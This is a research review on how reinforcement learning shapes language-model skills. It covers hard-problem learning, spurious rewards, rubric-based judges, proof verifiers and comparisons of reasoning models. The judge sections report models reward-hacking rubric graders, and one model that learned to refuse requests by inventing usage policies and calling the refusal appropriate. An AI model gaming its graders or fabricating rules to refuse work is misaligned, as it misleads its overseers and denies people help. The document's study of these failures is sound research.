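Reliability doesn't improve evenly either. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) tracked how Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero performed during training on 30 questions from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero is an open model with 7 billion weights, and its reinforcement learning started directly from the base model. Noukhovitch called a question hard if the base model failed it in all 32 attempts, and divided the rest evenly into medium and easy. At the start, the model solved the medium questions 3.8% of the time and the easy ones 22.7% of the time.

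The average score rose steadily during training, mostly because the model went from sometimes solving the easy questions to usually solving them. At the end, most of the hard questions still went unsolved in 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

We would expect something like this from the arithmetic of GRPO. If practice problems were as difficult as these questions, a group of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure 87% of the time at a success rate of 22.7%, but only 27% of the time at 3.8%. Some of the questions labeled hard may still have been within the model's reach, because a model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 72% chance of failing 32 times in a row.

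*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* reports that a model never learns to solve a substantial fraction of hard problems, even though it sometimes answers them correctly during training and earns the reward. The paper attributes this to flaws in how the model represents these problems internally. Adding varied versions of the training data did not fix those flaws.

### Attempts to teach the hard problems

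To remedy this, Noukhovitch proposes a training method called Never Give Up, which directs effort at the hard problems. The post applies it to mathematics on a larger scale and to code. Other researchers have tried helping the model until it starts to succeed. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition problems (about 7%). Most of these problems contributed nothing throughout ordinary training. With guidance from a teacher, the model gave a mix of right and wrong answers to them, so the training program had something to reward.

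A model that learns to solve problems with hints doesn't always learn to solve them without hints. Yang trained a model with 8 billion weights on physics problems that it almost never solved, and tried five ways of supplying each problem's physical setup as a hint. The hints changed how the model behaved during training, but Yang could not show that they improved performance on new problems more than plain reinforcement learning did. Two released models trained with hints of this kind, QuestA and KnowRL, had a reach of at most 1.8 points.

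Training a model only on hard problems can make it worse at easy ones. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Training on the hard problems steadily raised pass@128 on those the base model could not solve, so the model gained new abilities. But with prolonged training it gradually forgot how to solve easy problems, and both its single-attempt accuracy and its overall pass@128 fell. A developer who wants a model to solve harder mathematics may therefore need to keep easy problems in the training mixture.

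### Problems that a model loses

Pass@256 may stay the same even when training greatly changes which problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts but a later version solved, and others that the base model solved but a later version did not. The model could solve some of the newly solved problems after two passes through the training data but not after 20. The overall score fell when losses exceeded gains. Yue and colleagues' curves are therefore compatible with some new learning, and stopping training earlier may preserve more of it.

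Training can also leave a model almost unable to solve problems it used to solve. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed 150 problems through training, with 320 attempts at each. The model solved 91 of them at step 50 but only 58 at step 275, all of which it had also solved at step 50. The later model then failed all 33 lost problems again when given up to 2,048 attempts at each. If its success rate on a problem had been even 0.2%, it would have had a 98% chance of solving that problem at least once in 2,048 attempts. It solved 33 comparison problems, chosen from those it could still solve, within 64 attempts.

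*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) offers two explanations for such losses. Learning to solve some problems can make correct solutions to others less likely, which the paper calls negative interference. Training also favors solutions that the base model already found likely and suppresses rare ones, because the model is rewarded only for solutions it writes. The model then does worse on problems that need an unusual method, because it has settled on its usual one. This is the negative coupling in Shu and Wei's theory, here between two problems in the same subject.

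### Combining skills the model already has

On long tasks, better reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. If it can't recover from a mistake, it will complete the task about once in 29,000 attempts, and its pass@256 will be below 1%. If training raises its accuracy to 99.5% per step, it will complete 37% of its attempts. A researcher who tested only the whole task would conclude that training had created a skill, although the model could already do each step most of the time. Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't add new skills comes from competition problems with short answers, so it may not extend to software projects or long proofs.

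A model also has to learn to put steps together. Yuan and colleagues (2025), as described by Hu, Gu and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning could teach this if the model had first learned the separate skills by imitation. The models then solved new combinations, and more of their remaining errors came from individual steps rather than from combining them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in Countdown, the game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had practiced with, and problems with arrangements of operations they had never practiced.

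Even there, progress was uneven. The models mastered balanced expressions, such as (3 + 5) × (2 + 4), before deeply nested ones. They remained unreliable when most of the operations were on the right-hand side, as in 3 × (5 + (2 × 4)), although people who can solve one of these expressions can usually solve the other.

Other experiments found much less ability to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills but left out every problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required both. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

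*Select and Improve* (2026) found that the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on a few examples the model had imitated beforehand. The tasks were chains of short algebra problems, with results carried from one part to the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts if the model had already imitated some two-part solutions. If it had imitated only single problems, reinforcement learning on the same chains brought no improvement. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that the shortest practice chain had three parts, so a model that had never linked two problems would almost never have earned a reward.

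Developers can also supply combined problems during reinforcement learning itself. *Composition-RL* (2026) built two-part problems in which the model needed the answer to the first part to solve the second. It then tested models on three-part problems, which neither group had practiced:

| Model size (weights) | After practice on single problems | After practice on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
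| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but practice on individual skills was not always enough for the combined tasks. Combining skills seems to require its own training data, so a model trained on many examples from each of two subjects may still fail at a task that joins them if it saw few such tasks in training.

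### Controlling what a model sees in pretraining

None of these experiments varied the models' pretraining, so the researchers could only infer what its coverage contributed. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested pretraining coverage and reinforcement learning together, using artificial reasoning problems generated from a fixed set of elementary operations. The researchers could therefore control exactly what a model encountered at each stage of training and check every step of its solutions.

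In the experiments with artificial problems, a model needed some exposure to rare contexts in pretraining before it could apply its reasoning there after reinforcement learning, but a minimal amount was enough. Skill therefore depended more on whether exposure passed a threshold than on how much there was. In translation, by contrast, each tenfold increase in web text was associated with about the same gain in quality. This may be because the artificial problems used the same operations in every context, whereas each human language has its own words and grammar to learn.

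Adding a stage of mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning also helped. With the same total computing power, mid-training plus reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on the hardest problems outside the training distribution. The experiment gives direct evidence that thin coverage in the training data can keep a model from benefiting from a good verifier. Because the problems were artificial, the results don't show how much text about law or Finnish would be enough.

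A model passes the threshold for simple mathematics early in pretraining. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. From around 10 billion tokens of pretraining onward, reinforcement learning alone gave better single-attempt scores than imitating worked solutions, and did about as well as imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens.

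*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) ran a similar comparison, but gave some of the saved copies correct rewards and others rewards assigned at random, regardless of which answers were right. The earliest copies barely improved with either. Copies from later in pretraining improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. Some copies from mid-training, the stage after pretraining, reached high accuracy even with random rewards.

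### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Random rewards had already unsettled the field in 2025. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Alibaba's model specialized in mathematics, with several kinds of reward that should have taught it little or nothing. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by a contributor to the project, gives the gains on MATH500:

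| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 24.6 |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 23.2 |
| Correct answers to a single training problem | 21.4 |
| Wrong answers only | 21.2 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 19.8 |
| Chance | 15.8 |

By these figures, knowing which answers were right accounted for only about 9 of the 25 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports larger gains for both random and correct rewards, with a similar gap between them. It also reports that random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse, and that most of the gains disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

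The review describes three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Under a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while the limit has no effect on a token at 85%, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping limits increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, so the model's existing habits grow stronger. One of Qwen2.5-Math's habits was reasoning in computer code, which happened to work well on these problems.

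Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is another explanation. When researchers showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

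Neither explanation accounts for all the results. According to the third account in the review, the effect of clipping is too small to matter and strong models outside the Qwen family also improve, which suggests that the strength of the starting model is the deciding factor. The experiments used different prompts and settings, so the review leaves the question open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that prompt format alone can substantially change Qwen-Math's starting score, and a low starting score leaves room for a large gain.

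An experiment without any training shows the same problem. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) began base models' answers with a few fixed tokens that the researchers had selected using mathematics problems. For Olmo-3-7B, these were a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Adding these tokens raised the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 51.6% to 70.0%. If the same increase had followed mathematics training, it would have looked like strong transfer from mathematics to code. The effect depended on the model and the prompt, and with a different prompt, the tokens selected for the Qwen models lowered their scores.

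These results weaken the evidence from many of the experiments on transfer, which used Qwen models and older benchmarks. In the Guru experiments, for example, models improved at mathematics after practice in almost any subject, and some of that improvement may have needed no relevant practice. A convincing test of new skill needs problems written after the model's training data was collected, a comparison with random rewards, and more than one family of models.

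### Unevenness within a subject and between subjects

The Matthew effect makes a subject more uneven at first, because success rates rise fastest on problems the model already solves moderately often. As success rates on the easy problems approach 100%, the medium ones should begin to catch up, while problems the model never solves stay where they were. A long training run would then tend to divide a subject into problems the model almost always solves and problems it almost never solves, with few in between. A single average score would hide this division. No experiment here followed a leading model long enough to confirm that it happens.

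How easy a task is for reinforcement learning to improve depends on how often the base model already succeeds at it, which may have little to do with how easy people find it. Some elementary failures should be simple to repair. For example, the five best models in Kelly and colleagues' exam lacked only consistency, which reinforcement learning is good at providing. A simple task that a model never gets right, such as the almost-solved boards in Bhatia's puzzle, would need new examples before reinforcement learning could help.

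The gap between subjects can widen even when performance improves in all of them. In Yang's study, the models had practiced mathematics and almost no physics. Reliability rose by an average of 3 points in physics, and by about 8 points in competition mathematics among models that initially finished at least 90% of their answers. The two averages were calculated slightly differently. The starting models were already much stronger in mathematics, with 85% to 91% of their finished answers correct on MATH500, compared with 21% to 56% on the physics problems.

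## Experiments with rewards for work that has no automatic check

One possible reason models give poor medical advice or write dull prose is that no program can grade the results. To test this explanation, researchers can supply a substitute check and see whether the weak skill improves. The substitute is usually a second language model, called a judge, which scores answers during training. This is a more direct test than experiments on mathematics problems with definite answers, which can't show whether the missing check causes the weakness.

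### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 20,000 medical questions, each with its own rubric. One question describes a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications.

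The rubric for this question has seven criteria. The table applies four of them to two invented answers. Answer A calculates 780 correctly and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | No | Yes |
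| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | Yes | No |
| Points earned, out of 17 | | 8 | 9 |

The reward is the points earned divided by the points available, which is 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B. GRPO then works as it does with a verifier, using 16 answers per group. As with other graded scores, a group can be useful for training even if none of its answers is fully correct.

The example also shows a weakness, since an unsafe dose lowers answer A's score very little. In the training runs that added up criteria, Gunjal and colleagues gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0 and "important" ones 0.7. With those weights, A and B would both score 0.5.

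GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics from reference answers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini served as judge. The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, this method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training with the same judge and no rubric. A smaller experiment, tested on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, shows where such gains come from:

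| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates answers from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the plain rating by 12 points, but simply showing the judge a reference answer gained almost 8 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer contains.

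Gunjal and colleagues compared the judges with people by pairing answers that practitioners had approved with altered versions of the same answers. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and small judges improved most. This test didn't use the trained model's own answers, on which a judge is most likely to go wrong. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training and also graded the final HealthBench results, so any bias it had could have affected both.

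### When scores rise and answers get worse

A model can learn what a judge rewards without getting better at the task. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on 12,519 medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a panel of three stronger models apply the same rubrics to the same answers.

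GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel about 83% of the time when grading the untrained model's answers. Every 25 steps during training, the researchers checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just started to credit. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. Often the answer met only half of a two-part criterion, or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although GPT-4o-mini's scores were still rising.

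A better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, greatly reduced the problem. It agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score rose until training ended. The panel was also made up of models, but it agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

Even the better judge could not correct for what the rubrics left out. When judges from the panel compared whole answers, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts if they used the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% if they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but far wordier, and they contained more errors. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for avoiding faults. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the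 ways it could mislead.

Adding up the criteria causes a separate problem, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which proposes ProRubric as a successor to Gunjal and colleagues' method. A model can make up for missing the most important point by adding easy advice that nobody asked for. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", a model trained this way replied with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

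ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. The choice of groups affects the scores. If the formula, the calculation steps and the safe dose formed one group in the bicarbonate example, answer A would fall from 0.47 to 0, and answer B would fall to 0.24 because it lacks the calculation.

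The table gives results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
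| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none. But ProRubric still left the model well below its starting point on the physicians' criteria. Training the model to imitate good answers to the same kind of prompts worked better, raising appropriateness to 66.3 and matching ProRubric on HealthBench. DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the criteria in all these tests, so the scores reflect another model's judgments and may differ from those physicians would have given.

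Researchers have also tried changing the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random so that the model can't rely on a fixed list. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a conference talk, reports that updating the criteria by comparing the model's latest answers worked better than fixed rubrics written by people. A fixed rubric can also become too easy. In one run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers earned full credit in 41.2% of groups late in training, and such groups give GRPO no training signal about quality. Some answers scored well merely because they claimed to be correct.

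A judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit, but a model can still learn to fool it, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their 8-billion-weight Llama model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare the refusal appropriate. This also fooled judges not used in its training. In a benchmark's creative-writing section, the model won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several leading models of the time.

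Human ratings sometimes confirm a gain, though a smaller one than model judges find. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a blind comparison of a trained model with the original, decided by majority vote. Four model judges favored the trained model on 63.3% of prompts and the original on 13.3%. Human raters favored the trained model on 50.7% and the original on 8.7%, with more ties. The human raters were not experts, and the comparison was small.

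### Judges of open-ended writing

For writing, researchers first trained judge models on people's choices. *RLMR* (2025) used 200,000 examples in which a person had picked the better of two responses. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a judge to compare two pieces of writing, then used its judgments to train a writing model. Collecting this many choices is expensive, and non-expert raters may not recognize the best writing.

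Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, avoided collecting new ratings by using published work as the standard. They removed a section from a research paper, had a model write a replacement, and asked judges which version was better. Leading models acting as judges chose the replacement over the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, and they chose it every time when they scored with an ordinary model-written rubric. Training a model against such a judge would reward the faults that the judge overlooks.

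The researchers assumed that the expert's section was better than the model's and revised the rubrics until the scores agreed. In each round, one model wrote rubrics from a set of instructions, and a judge used them to score both sections. Another model then examined the cases where the expert's section had scored lower and revised the instructions. The process used only 52 sections from 13 papers. On papers not used for the revisions, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The first rubrics had rewarded sections that summarized the whole paper, while the later ones rewarded sections that were selective and concise.

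Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with these rubrics on 2,244 sections from 561 computer-science papers, using a much larger Qwen model as the judge. They repeated the method for continuations of published stories and for Wikipedia sections. GPT-5.6 scored the results on new examples, on a scale where the human original gets 10:

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
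|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of research papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The trained model had an advantage in the comparison with other models because it had practiced on rubrics of the same kind. But in blind comparisons with the untrained version, the researchers also preferred the trained model's paper sections by 16 to 2 and its stories by 19 to 1. They knew the subjects well, since the papers were their own, but the test was small and they had invented the method, so others need to repeat it.

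Li and colleagues attribute the weak result on Wikipedia partly to a judge that was not good enough. Thin data coverage may also have contributed. A model continuing a story can work from the earlier text, but the Wikipedia task gives only a title and a heading. The model therefore has to know the facts already, and rewarding good prose would not teach it those facts.

A generally capable model can still be a poor judge of creative writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that when models were asked which of two texts was more creative, every post-trained judge failed a basic check that the base models passed. One judge chose a story's scrambled words over the story itself 87% of the time.

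### Graders of mathematical proofs

Answer keys and Lean can check only part of mathematics, because most proofs are written in ordinary prose. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to grade prose proofs and used it to train a model that writes them.

Researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that asked for proofs, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the attempts. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with small gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. They then trained a verifier, a model that scores proofs, by giving it more reward the closer its score came to the mathematician's. If it gave 1 to a proof that the mathematician had scored 0.5, it earned 0.5.

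The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while describing an error that wasn't there. To prevent this, the researchers added a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported errors are real and justify the score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as judged by the meta-verifier, then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

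The proof-writing model earned reward for its proof and for assessing that proof honestly. As it improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers produced these by running the verifier many times on each new proof and using the meta-verifier to confirm any errors it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced all human grading. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure.

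Mathematicians also graded the final system's proofs for competitions used as tests. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results required a lot of computing, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 checks of each proof, and up to 16 rounds of revision. Because people graded the proofs, a model that had only learned to satisfy its verifier could not have achieved these results.

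General-purpose models are less reliable graders. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They had planted errors in correct proofs, and two experts graded each result from 0 to 7. Agreement between the experts was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and every model agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. *QEDBENCH* (2026) likewise describes standard model judges as correlating poorly with experts on university-level proofs.

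Ospanov and colleagues narrowed the difference without retraining the models. In their method, a model writes a justification for each possible grade. It then rates how fair these justifications are, making more attempts for the grades that look most plausible. Compared with the best earlier grading method, agreement with experts rose by 26.4% and average error fell by 14%.

### Checkability as a cost

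Wei's verifier's law treats ease of checking as a property of the task. These experiments suggest that ease of checking also depends on the judges available, and that a task can become easier to check. DeepSeek's researchers needed mathematicians to grade the first proofs but not the last ones. Li and colleagues got a usable standard of good writing from work that experts had already published.

Good judges are still expensive to run. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning judge used as many processors as the model it was training. GPT-OSS-120B also cost substantially more than GPT-4o-mini, which is partly why researchers still use weak judges.

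Longer training also requires a more accurate judge. GPT-4o-mini graded most criteria correctly on the untrained model's answers, but by the end of training most of the new credits it gave were wrong, because training had favored the answers it misjudged. A judge can therefore be accurate enough to compare finished models, or to guide a few hundred steps of training, but not accurate enough for a long run. A program that runs software tests can have loopholes too, but a developer can fix them more easily than a judge's vague standard for relevance.

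In one comparison, replacing an exact check with a model's judgment removed most of the gain from training. Li and colleagues built programming tasks for a small model and used software tests to choose those of suitable difficulty. Training on these tasks raised the model's average score from 21.0 to 34.0. When a model judge chose the tasks instead, the score rose only to 25.0. Software tests supplied the rewards in both cases, so the whole difference came from the judge's poorer choice of tasks.

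The experiments support checkability as one cause of uneven skill, because models improved at proofs and stories once they had a substitute check. But they don't show that the missing check was the main cause. In the ProRubric comparison, imitating good answers worked at least as well as rubric rewards on HealthBench, so more good examples can sometimes fix a weakness that seems to come from the lack of a check. However, imitation did slightly worse than rubric rewards on average across seven benchmarks in that comparison, and it did worse on HealthBench in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. Most of the experiments also used models with 4 billion to 27 billion weights, which have more room for improvement than the largest models.

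### Skills without a good judge

Choosing research questions is hard to reward because a question's value may take years to become clear. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as a substitute for that value, training a judge model to predict which of two papers from the same field and year had received more. The best version chose correctly in 82.7% of held-out pairs, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, and did about as well on papers published after those in its training data.

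The researchers then used a judge of this kind to train a model that proposes research ideas. The judge compared each idea in a group with all the others, and the idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A panel of models rated the trained model's ideas above those of the untrained model. But citations also reflect fashion and the size of a field, and a proposal that nobody has carried out has no citations to check the judge's prediction against.

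Li and colleagues' work on benchmark design suggests that expert direction still helps. They asked an AI agent to create a test that was valid and hard for current models. Working alone, the agent chose its own subject and produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98%. When a researcher specified what to measure and how, and supplied the sources, the same model scored 65.9% on one resulting test and 84.4% on another. The agent worked alone in only one run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

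The pacing of a long story is also difficult to reward, because a judge would have to assess the whole book. Li and colleagues scored single continuations that started in the middle of a scene, and such a passage can match an author's style perfectly while the plot around it drags. A novel of 100,000 words takes roughly 130,000 tokens, so generating a single group of 16 attempts would take about two million tokens, not counting the judge's reading. Checking that judge against people would require readers to finish many of those novels.

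## Released models compared before and after reasoning training

Most training experiments use models far smaller than the ones the public uses. To get evidence at full scale, researchers can compare commercial models that differ in how much reasoning training they received. Each pair is a natural experiment, because a company made the change for its own reasons and outsiders can study the results. But companies usually change several things at once, so a gap in performance between two models may have little to do with reasoning training.

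### Scores by domain in three pairs of models

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares it with GPT-4o, then the company's main chat model. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt was 9.3% and o1-preview's was 44.6%. In simulated contests from the programming site Codeforces, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1-preview in the 62nd. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, o1-preview scored only 4 points higher.

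OpenAI also showed human trainers anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended requests and asked which they preferred. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not in some language tasks. For example, they preferred GPT-4o for "personal writing", according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

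Two later pairs allow a closer comparison, because the two models in each pair share a base model. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and its paper *DeepSeek-R1* compares the model with DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B, Instruct, which answers directly, and Thinking, which writes out long reasoning first. The table gives scores in percent, with the domains ordered roughly from most to least checkable.

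| Domain | GPT-4o → o1-preview | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Qwen3 Instruct → Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 9.3 → 44.6 | 39.2 → 79.8 | 70.3 → 92.3 |
| Programming contests | 11 → 62 | 58.7 → 96.3 | 51.8 → 74.1 |
| Instructions about form (IFEval) | – | 86.1 → 83.3 | 88.7 → 87.8 |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | – | 42.0 → 49.2 | – |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 50.6 → 73.3 | 59.1 → 71.5 | 77.5 → 81.1 |
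| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.0 → 92.3 | 88.5 → 90.8 | 93.1 → 93.8 |
| Open-ended requests | – | 70.0 → 87.6 | 79.2 → 79.7 |
| Creative or personal writing | People preferred GPT-4o | – | 87.5 → 86.1 |

Comparisons across a row are less reliable than comparisons within a pair, because the tests and scoring differ. Alibaba used the 2025 AIME and a corrected version of MMLU. Alibaba's programming score is the share of problems solved, while the other two columns give a percentile among human contestants. Language models graded the answers to the open-ended requests and to Alibaba's creative-writing test.

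The top two rows and the bottom row fit the checkability account well. In all three pairs, scores in mathematics and programming contests rose by at least 20 points, while writing scores stayed level or fell slightly. The pattern therefore held until at least mid-2025.

The middle rows fit less well. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as "use no commas" or "write at least 400 words", yet scores slipped in both pairs with reported results. DeepSeek also acknowledged that R1 was worse than V3 at producing JSON, a data format that a program can validate. R1 gained almost 18 points on open-ended requests, which have no exact check.

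DeepSeek's training stages explain that last gain. The company reported scores for intermediate versions of R1 in its September 2025 *Nature* paper. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers greatly improved performance in mathematics and code but made little difference on open-ended requests. A final stage, which added rewards from models that predict human preferences, raised the open-ended score by about 25 points and barely changed performance in mathematics. Each kind of reward mainly improved the kind of work it graded, as in the controlled experiments on transfer. These versions come from one sequence of training, so comparing them provides better evidence than comparing separate products.

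### Gains from calculation, and gains from knowledge

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. A program grades every one in the same way, by comparing a letter with the answer key. OpenAI reports o1-preview's results for each subject:

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 29.9 |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 19.7 |
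| Biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 4.3 |

GPT-4o began at about 60% in both physics and biology, so it had about the same room to improve in each. The gains more likely differ because physics questions usually require a derivation or a calculation, while more of the biology questions depend on knowing a fact. The biology result is uncertain, however, because only 19 of the questions are about biology, so a gain of 4.3 points amounts to less than one question.

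A much larger body of evidence is consistent with this. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks an ordinary model to write out its steps before answering. They combined results from more than 100 papers and ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Writing out the steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic, but only 0.7 on everything else. On MMLU, up to 95% of the improvement came from cases where the question or the model's answer contained an equals sign.

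Sprague and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so written steps already helped far more in mathematics than in other subjects before developers rewarded models for using them well. Part of the pattern in the three pairs may therefore come from the nature of the tasks. Writing down intermediate results helps a model multiply several numbers, but writing more can't help it work out which enzyme a drug blocks if it never learned that fact.

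Longer reasoning could also produce uneven gains, which weakens the case that checkable rewards caused them. Tasks that benefit from written steps tend to have exact answers, so both explanations predict large gains in mathematics. Their predictions differ for open-ended work that needs long analysis, such as weighing the evidence in a legal case. Chain-of-thought prompting is an easy way to test them on such work, since it changes how long the model reasons without changing its training.

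The choice of measure also affects how uneven the gains appear. In points, o1-preview's improvement over GPT-4o was eight times as large on AIME as on MMLU, but GPT-4o had only 12 points left to gain on MMLU. Measured by errors, the gains were similar, with o1-preview making 39% fewer errors than GPT-4o on AIME and 36% fewer on MMLU. The finished o1 made 72% fewer errors than GPT-4o on AIME but only 23% fewer on MMLU. A high starting score can make a broad improvement look narrow, but it doesn't explain all of the difference between mathematics and general knowledge.

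### Other differences within each pair

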